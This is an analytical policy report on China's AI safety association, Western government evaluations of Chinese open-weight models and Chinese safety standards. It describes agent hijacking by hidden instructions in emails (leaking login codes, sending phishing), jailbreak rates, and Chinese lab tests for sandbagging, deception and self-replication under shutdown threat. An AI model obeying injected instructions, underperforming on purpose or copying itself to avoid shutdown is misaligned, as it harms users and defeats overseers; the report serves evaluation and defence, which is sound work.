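Fu gives the association diplomatic weight, though its website did not list her when Singer and colleagues wrote. She heads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which has long held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks. In February 2026, CISS met the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, in Munich. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a CISS report on the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, describes such misuse as an important topic at the meeting.

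Andrew Yao gives CnAISDA its scientific standing. He is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and runs Tsinghua's AI college. Xi Jinping has publicly praised his scientific work. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans and said "we are going to be eliminated" if people did nothing.

Xue Lan is CnAISDA's link to domestic policy. Besides advising the State Council, he chaired the science ministry's advisory committee that published a set of ethical norms in 2021, including a requirement that AI always remain under human control.

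Foreign researchers could already meet all three in unofficial dialogues, so CnAISDA mainly adds permission to speak for China. That could be useful. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that at the first US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts. CnAISDA has technical people who could attend such a meeting with some official standing.

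How much official standing CnAISDA has is uncertain. Fu wrote that the association had government support, but for five months no official confirmed it in public. Then, at a conference in July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, said that the members had founded it "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) identifies this as the first such confirmation. Singer and colleagues had named the same commission as a possible sponsor a month earlier. Support can mean anything from funding to a lack of objection, and Huo's remark does not reveal who, if anyone, gives the association instructions.

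### A representative that does not test

Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government at home. It does not test frontier models itself, and they saw few signs that it would take on the domestic work of the British and American institutes. Several of its members do run tests, though the quality varies. A British evaluator who wanted to compare results would therefore need an introduction to Shanghai AI Lab or CAICT.

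After visiting Shanghai a year later, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) described, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a division of labour in which Shanghai AI Lab builds many of the tools for testing models while researchers in Beijing work out which risks matter and how to govern them. On this account, CnAISDA is one part of a wider network, so its lack of a testing team matters less than it seems. But outsiders still have to find out which member is responsible for what, and the network has no independent evaluator whose findings the other members must accept.

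### From a public plenary to a closed room

The association's first large event after Paris was a three-hour public session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It was the conference's first main session to deal explicitly with AI safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned there that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Concordia considered the remark significant because CAICT tests models and helps write standards. The session also produced a revised set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies.

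The next summer's event was smaller and more technical. On 18 July 2026, during the same conference, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening dialogue on evaluation, standards and cooperation. Its co-hosts were the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies and three Tsinghua institutes, including Fu's CISS. Yao opened the meeting by reporting his team's progress on safety benchmarks and automated testing. The risks he named were misuse, loss of control over AI systems that work for long periods, and the erosion of people's ability to think. He argued that trust depends on open methods, shared standards and tests that others can repeat, a position close to what the Network had agreed in San Diego.

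Xue then spoke about measuring national AI capability, Xu Wei of Tsinghua spoke about safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Lab presented a "maturity model", a scale for grading safety capability. The participants then discussed evaluation methods, the role of safety institutes, and mutual recognition of standards. Mutual recognition would be a large step, because it usually means accepting a test done under the other side's rules without repeating it.

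*Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, says more than 70 people attended. They included science officials from foreign embassies and members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, India and other countries. It does not mention any foreign AI safety institute. An embassy official can report the discussion to London but probably could not question Xu Wei about how his benchmark scores a partial answer.

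The dialogue appears to be the association's most recent public event. It produced no announced test, standard or agreement, and the hosts published no technical findings from it. Attending offered institutes some informal conversation and perhaps an early look at the maturity model, and they gave up little because the meeting required no access to their models. BAAI was still listed as a founding member, so the 2025 American listing had not broken up the coalition.

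### Can its experts speak freely?

Testers need a counterpart who is free to say whether a Chinese model failed a safety test. Yu Xiaohui, the president of CAICT, is also its deputy party secretary. In May 2026 he wrote about AI competition for *Qiushi*, the party's leading journal, and began with Xi's instructions on the subject (Yu (2026), in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*). Someone in his position cannot easily tell foreigners that a national champion has released an unsafe model, or that a test of AI *anquan* is mostly a test of political obedience. Contacts close to Chinese regulators told Graylin and colleagues that "safety" in practice means security and control of information.

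Yet some of these people say alarming things in public, such as Yao's warning about elimination. In April 2026 he and other scientists issued a statement in London warning that people with limited technical skill might acquire some of a state's hacking capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's AIR in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). Chinese institutions also publish unflattering results. A major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

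This reply is only partly convincing, because warnings about AI in general fit the official line that humans must keep control of it, and a finding about most models need not embarrass any particular company. It would take more candour for an expert to report a named laboratory's accident before the government had decided to admit it, and there is no public example of CnAISDA doing so. That gap matters less for open-weight models, where a foreign institute can check what it is told, than for unreleased models or accidents inside a company.

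### Can it commit anyone?

CnAISDA also does not regulate companies and cannot compel anyone to act. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that its strongest technical member, Shanghai AI Lab, can demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, or that the lab's results influence whether regulators approve one. The lab also builds its own models, so it would be judging competitors. CAICT invites companies to register for its safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

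The company commitments show how much persuasion can achieve. An industry alliance linked to CAICT published the first version in December 2024, with 17 signatories including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, and modelled it closely on the commitments companies made at the Seoul summit. The July 2025 version added a promise to take part in international dialogue and a somewhat vague one to prevent risks in "frontier fields". Concordia reports that five companies joined the original 17, but AI Frontiers says that DeepSeek and some other important companies were missing from the second round. Companies can apparently drop out of such a scheme without explanation. CAICT's website lists 43 ways signatories put the promises into practice, but Concordia found the descriptions too general to reveal what any single company does.

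Supporters of contact can answer that the British and American institutes cannot bind their developers either. The comparison is fair, so neither side should ask the other for promises about private companies. CnAISDA can still pass ideas to people with more power. A domestic version of the Seoul commitments reached Chinese companies without a treaty, and Singer and colleagues consider this kind of borrowing more durable than a formal international framework.

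How far a proposal raised with CnAISDA gets will depend on which ministry has to act on it. CAICT and CCID are both under the industry ministry, so a proposal on testing standards can reach that ministry fairly directly. No member belongs to the Cyberspace Administration, so an agreement that needed its consent would require talks between officials, which CnAISDA could at most help prepare.

### Where the information goes

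The most serious objection for a security agency is that CnAISDA's members also have contacts in China's military and security establishment. CCID offers testing services to the military industry and helps turn joint military and civilian innovations into products. In January 2026, a month before the Munich talks with Brookings, CISS hosted a forum on AI and international security. Participants included people from the National Defense University, which trains senior officers, and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that foreign analysts widely associate with the Ministry of State Security. Militarisation of AI was one of the topics, according to Fudan University's *CGAIG Participates in CISS Forum on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2026).

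None of this proves that CISS passes on what foreigners tell it. Think tanks in Washington and London also talk to their own armed forces, and the British institute has a formal partnership with a defence laboratory, so a Chinese scientist has similar reasons to be careful. But people in China have less legal protection if they would rather not help. China's National Intelligence Law requires people to cooperate with intelligence work and to keep secret what they know of it. If the security services questioned a Tsinghua professor after a meeting, the professor could not lawfully warn the foreign guest.

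A foreign institute can answer most of this objection by sharing only what it would tell a Chinese observer at the Network. But if staff may say only what they could have published, they need a better reason to travel than handing over information. They could go to ask how a Chinese laboratory obtained a puzzling score, or to agree with their counterparts on what counts as an incident.

### What the law allows

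The clearest legal problem is that BAAI is on the Entity List. It was added a month after CnAISDA's launch. According to AI Frontiers, such listings are generally based on an organisation's ties to foreign military activity.

Publication largely determines what an American tester can share. US export rules do not normally cover information that is already public, so CAISI staff could discuss a published evaluation report with a BAAI researcher. But passing on unpublished test code or detailed technical know-how, even in conversation, can count as a transfer of technology. The speaker may not know exactly when general discussion becomes technical assistance.

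The listing applies to BAAI and not to CnAISDA as a whole, but if BAAI staff attend a briefing for the coalition, BAAI is being briefed too. An American institute could meet Tsinghua or Shanghai AI Lab separately, or use only public material at joint meetings. A British institute has more freedom, but American export rules can still apply to controlled technology abroad, so it could not simply pass on an unpublished method it had received from CAISI. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

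Sanctions can affect scientific contact as well as trade. In March 2026 the China Association for Science and Technology and several other groups announced a boycott of a leading AI conference after it cited an American sanctions list to bar some Chinese scholars from submitting papers, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*. CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance* identifies the conference as NeurIPS. The Network had held its San Diego meeting alongside NeurIPS a few months earlier.

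At the 2026 World AI Conference, the request Graylin and colleagues heard most often was to remove companies from American restriction lists. Their Chinese contacts saw this as an easy way for the United States to show good faith. Sceptics reply that delisting gives a company real access to technology in return for goodwill. For BAAI, a narrower solution would be written guidance on which safety discussions are lawful, which would reduce legal uncertainty without opening trade.

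The Wolf Amendment, a condition Congress has attached to federal spending since 2011, bars NASA from working bilaterally with China unless it first certifies to Congress that the work carries no risk of leaking sensitive technology. The amendment also covers the White House science office but not NIST, CAISI's parent agency. In 2025, Singer and colleagues cited proposed legislation to restrict AI research with China more broadly as a sign that Washington had little interest in CnAISDA. CAISI's current limits seem to come more from export rules and its own mandate than from a specific ban.

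Beijing has begun to add its own restrictions. In July 2026 the press reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, and by the end of October China had new controls on AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* judged that these did not mean the end of open-weight releases. But a Chinese laboratory that wanted a foreign institute to test a model before release may now need the government's permission to send it.

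## Western government tests of Chinese models

An institute can test a Chinese open-weight model without an introduction from CnAISDA or the developer's consent. CAISI downloads the model's weights (its trained parameters) from the sharing site Hugging Face and runs the model on its own cloud servers. Between September 2025 and July 2026, it published five reports on Chinese models, one jointly with UK AISI. These reports give a good indication of how much a government can learn about Chinese AI without talking to anyone in China.

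### The DeepSeek report of September 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. CAISI published its report on DeepSeek on 30 September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and federal agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) explains that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself instead of using the company's online service. The results therefore describe the downloadable models, which may behave differently from the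 chatbot on DeepSeek's website.

The best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark, and in software engineering and hacking it solved over 20% more tasks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind", but the gap depended on the model and the subject. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 scored 74%, Opus 4 scored 47% and V3.1 scored 40%, according to scores CAISI reprinted in a later report. On a test of repairing real software faults, V3.1 scored 55% and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, scored 43%. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that is usually hawkish on China, pointed out that DeepSeek was almost level with the American models in science and mathematics.

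The security results were worse for DeepSeek. Some of them concern the hijacking of agents, which are models that carry out tasks using a person's email or files. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will obey them. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In CAISI's simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Ticong reports that, in one of the underlying results, R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

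CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. With the jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The findings on hijacking and jailbreaks are the most useful part of the report for safety, because DeepSeek can train against both weaknesses and its customers can add protections.

### How to score a political narrative

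CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models did. American officials had already been working on such a test, according to a government memo that Reuters described in July 2025 (*US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, carried by The Standard). Officials from the State and Commerce Departments asked Chinese models standard lists of questions in Chinese and English. They recorded whether the model engaged with each question and, if it did, how closely its answer matched Beijing's position, for instance on the disputed islands in the South China Sea.

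CAISI's test was similar. It had 190 questions that the models answered in their own words, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The fourfold difference is between fairly small percentages. Ticong reports that V3.1 followed misleading party narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, while the American models did so in 2 to 3%.

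In December 2025 CAISI defined its measure more exactly, in a report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The "CCP alignment score" is the percentage of the party's listed talking points on a question that a model's answer endorses, averaged across all the questions. An answer about Taiwan that endorses one of five listed talking points, for example, scores 20%. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, much the same as R1-0528, but 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI warned readers not to compare these scores with its earlier ones, because it had added questions and talking points since September.

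This kind of score is based on what a model asserts. A model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen killings repeats no talking point, so refusing would lower its score unless the graders account for refusals. The State and Commerce officials avoided this problem by scoring engagement separately. A talking point can also be true, and a model that agrees with a true one is not spreading misinformation.

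The Kimi results show that a model's answers can depend heavily on the language of the question. Policy Genome found the same when it put seven questions about the Ukraine war to six models, according to the think tank CEPA. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its Russian answers endorsed the Kremlin's claims or added misleading details. A government that tests only in English can miss such answers, so CAISI was right to test in four languages.

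### Objections to the tests

The harshest criticism of the September report came from Hartford, a developer of uncensored AI models who has an obvious interest in open ones. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he complained that CAISI had left out older American models and other open models such as Meta's Llama, had not tested for American bias, and had used private benchmarks that outsiders could not check. He noted that the report contained no evidence of backdoors or stolen data, yet discussed national security without distinguishing DeepSeek's app, which sends users' words to China, from the downloaded weights, which send no data.

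Hartford overstates the complaint about comparisons, since CAISI did include gpt-oss, an American open model, though one such model is a small sample. A more serious problem is that CAISI's 2026 report on GLM-5.2 compared safeguards by testing American models with extra filters that check requests and answers, and Chinese models without any. Closed models often come with these filters, while a downloaded model has only the refusals it learned in training. CAISI's reason is that people would use the models this way. The comparison is therefore useful to a buyer choosing between products, but less so to someone who wants to know whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully than American ones.

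CAISI has a good defense of its use of private benchmarks, since DeepSeek V4 Pro scored much lower on an unpublished test. Its record on cost is also better than its critics suggest. In September 2025, it announced that an American model could match DeepSeek V3.1's performance for 35% less. In May 2026, it compared V4 Pro with the one American model that was neither much weaker nor much more expensive per word, and V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI would probably have left that result out if it only wanted to advertise American products.

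Mixing security with trade promotion is harder to defend. In the September announcement, Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The announcement's key findings included a rise of nearly 1,000% in DeepSeek downloads since January, although popularity is not a security flaw. CAISI's instructions do require it to assess the spread of foreign AI and the state of international competition as well as vulnerabilities, but that mandate gives a Chinese engineer good reason to doubt the hijacking results, which deserve to be taken seriously. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) drew attention to the report's use of the phrase "adversary AI".

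CAISI's published summaries contain no equivalent test of how often models repeat Washington's official line. The reason is again its mandate, which covers "malign foreign influence" through adversaries' systems. The American models it tested answered the same questions about China, so they served as a baseline for Chinese narratives only. Outside researchers have partly filled this gap. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to DeepSeek-R1 and a group of other models, then measured how far each model's answers departed from the group's. It repeated the test with 100 questions on American political topics. DeepSeek-R1 stood out in all ten categories of Chinese topics, and no model stood out on the American ones.

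This supports CAISI's claim that DeepSeek has a particular problem with China. It does not settle whether American models have a similar one, because most of the comparison models were Western. If they all shared an American bias, none of them would stand out.

Political censorship is arguably a safety matter too. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on requests for various kinds of political content. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China, many of which appear in mainstream Western reporting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied with 70% of the harmless requests and 83% of those involving criticism of China. A tester who counts every refusal as a sign of safety would give DeepSeek credit for censorship. In research discussed by Lawfare, the security company CrowdStrike found that politically sensitive words such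 as "Tibet" could make a DeepSeek model behave worse. CrowdStrike added that other companies' models may have trigger words too. If political training can damage unrelated work, an institute has a technical reason to look for it, whatever its government thinks of the Chinese Communist Party.

Beijing's public reaction to the July memo was mild. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, did not address the memo itself but told Reuters that China was building a system of AI governance with "distinct national characteristics" that balanced development and security. He spoke more than two months before CAISI published its report, so he was not responding to its findings. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters.

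### The reports since then

CAISI's later reports are more technical, and the three from 2026 contain no results on political narratives.

| Published | Model | Main finding | Political narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best American models and much easier to hijack or jailbreak | Tested |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1 | Tested |
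| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind, and often cheaper than its nearest American equivalent | No results given |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with mixed safeguards | No results given |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models | No results given |

The GLM-5.2 report shows what careful outside testing can find. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system that kept inventing new attacks, and GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it flawed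 software and told it to build an attack, the model refused none of the ten tasks. Its safeguards apparently respond more to malicious wording than to dangerous work, which is useful for Z.ai to know.

CAISI used the settings that Z.ai recommended and reproduced two of the company's own scores, to make sure that errors in its set-up were not lowering the model's results. On the mathematics tests it also used a prompt that Z.ai had published; scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI therefore got from public documentation some of the help that a Chinese colleague might otherwise have provided.

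Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the joint report on it, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), concentrated on hacking. K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, against 24% for GLM-5.2. (CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21% on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, so a difference of a few points doesn't mean much.) K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

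The institutes also tested K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models got beyond step 28. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. They added that the simulation has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and an attack route that its designers deliberately included. The tests still gave two governments a rough idea of what kind of network a Chinese model could break into within days of its release.

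### How long defenders have

A July 2026 UK AISI study of how far open-weight models trail the frontier on cyber tasks found a gap of four to seven months for two Chinese models. This is consistent with CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.2 trails by about four months in hacking ability. The two findings are not fully independent, because the institutes work together and CAISI runs many of its tests on British software.

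Britain can work out this figure without Chinese help and use it for planning. If a closed American model learns to break into a certain kind of system in January, criminals may have a free model that can do the same by early summer, so the owners of those systems have until then to repair them.

UK AISI warned against generalising from the result. It covers only two Chinese models, and a gap in hacking does not establish a gap in biology or loss of control. The institute has also acknowledged that its set-up probably slightly underestimates what open-weight models can do at their best. In the Kimi K3 test, for example, each attempt on the simulated network was limited to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model that needs a lot of text to reason through a problem may reach that limit before it has shown everything it can do. An attacker with more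 money could keep going, so defenders would be wise to plan for the short end of the estimated range for the gap.

### What testers cannot reach from outside

Outside testing works best on a model whose developer has already published the weights. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their findings on 23 July. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark, while CAISI's other reports used many more. If Chinese companies start keeping their best models closed, as most leading American companies do, such limited testing may become normal. Foreign testers can't examine a model at all while a company is using it only internally.

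The staged release of K3 let the institutes finish their tests four days before the planned publication of the weights, when Moonshot could in principle still have delayed it or strengthened the safeguards. But to use that time, the institutes would have needed a contact at Moonshot who was willing to listen.

CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service, and it cautions that results there could differ, especially on security and safeguards. The difference can be large. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* found that a copy of DeepSeek-R1 hosted by Amazon did not give the unusual answers on Chinese topics that DeepSeek's own service gave. People who use DeepSeek's app may therefore encounter filters that CAISI has never measured. Testing the app would expose CAISI's private benchmarks, because the questions would go to a Chinese company's servers.

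Testers can also learn little from a model's weights about how the developer made it. The model's answers offer clues but no proof about whether a company removed dangerous biological research from the training data, since the model may have learned the material but not output it. DeepSeek has disclosed some details about its data, including that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. But Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found that the company had not made clear which material it gathered itself and which came from existing datasets. Uncertainty about training data also makes accusations of distillation hard to settle from a finished model.

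Tests of published weights cannot reveal accidents inside a company. If a model deceived its testers during training, or an agent escaped a test environment in a Shanghai laboratory, the weights would contain no record of it. Foreign governments would learn of it only if somebody in China told them or the damage spread.

### Does published criticism help?

Chinese developers can read CAISI's reports, and they have a commercial reason to fix the flaws they describe, since companies abroad will hesitate to give an agent access to their email if strangers can hijack it. Chinese models show some signs of progress. In September 2025 CAISI could easily hijack DeepSeek's models, and ten months later none of the publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2.

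But GLM-5.2 does not come from DeepSeek, the company CAISI had criticised by name. DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, including V4. Chinese engineers also had their own reasons to work on the problem. Ticong treats a safer version of R1, which Huawei made with Zhejiang University, as a separate development from the American report. At most, the evidence supports the view that foreign criticism may have added to existing pressure.

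Criticism of political content has had no visible effect. According to the July 2025 memo, each new generation of Chinese models showed more signs of censorship, and the 2026 results for DeepSeek V4 suggest that little has changed. DeepSeek can make its agents harder to hijack, but it cannot remove the censorship without breaking Chinese law, which requires its models to uphold socialist values. CAISI publishes its criticisms of hijacking and censorship together. An institute that wanted Chinese developers to act on its findings would do better to publish the political results separately.

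It is also hard to show that the reports have made Beijing less willing to talk. China held its second AI dialogue with Britain in May 2026, eight months after the DeepSeek report, though Britain had no part in that report. Chinese officials have larger grievances against Washington, such as the limits on chips. The language around the tests probably does more harm than the tests. A Chinese scientist can discuss a 94% jailbreak rate with a foreign colleague, but would find it much harder to be seen working with an office that calls Chinese models "adversary AI".

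Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker before the public, so that the maker has time to fix it. CAISI's published accounts of its 2026 tests do not mention warning Z.ai, DeepSeek or Moonshot in this way. A private warning would reveal little that CAISI was not about to publish anyway. UK AISI is better placed than CAISI to try this, and it would soon learn whether Moonshot replies.

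## What Chinese safety tests measure

To offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must show that the chatbot rarely produces prohibited content, and political content is first on the list. Chinese laboratories also test for the dangers that the British and American institutes study, such as hacking and models that deceive their operators, but developers can ignore most of that work without breaking any rules.

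### The exam for a public chatbot

The rules begin with China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services. Companies held back their chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration finished writing the measures, then released several major products once the measures took effect that August, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that the measures regulate the services directly and technical documents supply the detail. Article 17 of the measures calls for a security assessment. A TC260 document from early 2024 set the criteria for it, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

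*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard based on that document, took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security (the national police) helped draft it. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of "socialist core values", includes inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image and encouraging separatism, but also promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals' rights, and answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive uses such as medicine.

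The standard gives minimum sizes and pass marks for each check.

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |
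| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each medium, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

Developers must also reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". This limit and the list of 31 risks both come from TC260's earlier document, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. The software checks can use a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each type of violation of socialist core values and at least 100 for each type of discrimination.

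The questions a model should answer cover China's political system, history, geography and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A developer therefore can't pass the test by training its model to avoid politics. The model has to discuss the Chinese system without harming the national image. This requirement probably explains some of CAISI's results when it scored Chinese models on party narratives.

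### What the pass mark misses

A model can meet the pass marks on this exam while failing completely on one type of risk. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 50 about promoting terrorism, and the model answers all 50 badly. A typical sample of 1,000 questions would include about 25 of them, so the model would score about 97.5% if it got everything else right. It could also answer every terrorism question in the refusal test and still pass, because the minimum there is 20 questions out of 500, or 4%, and the standard allows a model to answer up to 5%. A regulator would presumably notice the problem, even though the model had met the pass marks.

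A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for insults to people from a particular province, but it would be useless as a limit on help with biological weapons, where one good answer could be enough. None of the 31 risks covers biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model, so the final version still has the gap that IAPS noticed in the first draft.

The standard also tests what a model writes more than what it can do, so developers tested mainly against it have good reason to train their models to produce acceptable text. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT's first published test results of 2026 showed that AI agents on phones and other devices rarely produced harmful content, but that many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. CAISI found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2.

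It's also uncertain how strictly anyone applies the standard. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that China can enforce the more demanding parts while its companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

### Shanghai AI Lab's tests for frontier risks

Shanghai AI Lab has published the most detailed work on catastrophic risk of any CnAISDA member. In 2025 it wrote a risk management framework with Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise based in Beijing and Singapore. Testers using the framework consider where a model will operate, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's capabilities would make that harm possible. The framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk.

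Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) reports tests of AI models in seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, AI research without human control, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. No model crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed the lower yellow line for self-replication or deception, but no model crossed it for hacking or uncontrolled AI research.

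The lab updated five of the seven areas in February 2026, leaving biology and collusion for later. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) lists 13 models, eight Chinese and five American. The Chinese models include Kimi K2, GLM-4.7 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and the American ones include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The list includes no DeepSeek models and none of the lab's own.

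The lab tested the models' hacking skills with Cybench, a public set of challenges that CAISI also used on DeepSeek. The models had to break into a server or program and find a hidden piece of text. They solved easy and medium challenges quickly but failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). They usually succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own mistakes. The lab also expanded its own harder test, PACEbench, to 32 simulated environments in which a model has to find a weakness and build a working attack by itself.

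Other tests look for behaviour that developers in any country would not want. One measures whether a model deliberately does badly in an evaluation to hide what it can do. Another checks whether an agent copies itself to other machines when repeatedly threatened with shutdown. Liu and colleagues found that mixing 1 to 5% flawed examples into the training data made a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. They also tested remedies. One form of training reduced the effect of manipulative arguments on models' opinions by up to 62%, while reminding agents to be safe gave only superficial protection against bad habits they had picked up from their own memory and tools.

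An evaluator in London would recognise nearly all of this. Shanghai AI Lab and CAISI both used Cybench without needing each other's permission, and the overlap gives them a shared subject for technical discussion. But the lab tested models that were already available, so its results show what Chinese researchers can measure, not whether any developer delayed a release because of them.

### Other Chinese tests

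CAICT moved towards the same subjects in February 2026, when it released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, which added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to earlier tests of content and resistance to attack. AI Safety in China welcomed the change but pointed out that CAICT's published results had narrowed in 2025 to false statements and the security of coding models. CAICT's testing plans for the first half of 2026 included only some of the new subjects. It also publishes its results without naming the models, so a foreign institute can't check them against its own.

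Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance published *ForesightSafety Bench*, a test suite for frontier risks, the same month (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). According to Graylin and colleagues, it is part of Zeng's effort to direct Chinese research towards catastrophic and even existential risks.

Concordia AI runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform that tracks models over time. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July 2026, and in August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold, according to AI Safety in China. An index can rise that much because models have become more dangerous or because the testers have changed the scale, so the announcement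 is more a reason to examine the underlying tests than a measure of danger.

Concordia publishes that newsletter, so it has an interest in showing that Chinese safety work is serious. It has also gained access to a major developer, Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2. In November 2026, Concordia published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with three contributors from Z.ai (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Participating doesn't bind Z.ai to anything, but some of its staff have now worked with outsiders on managing the risks of open-weight models.

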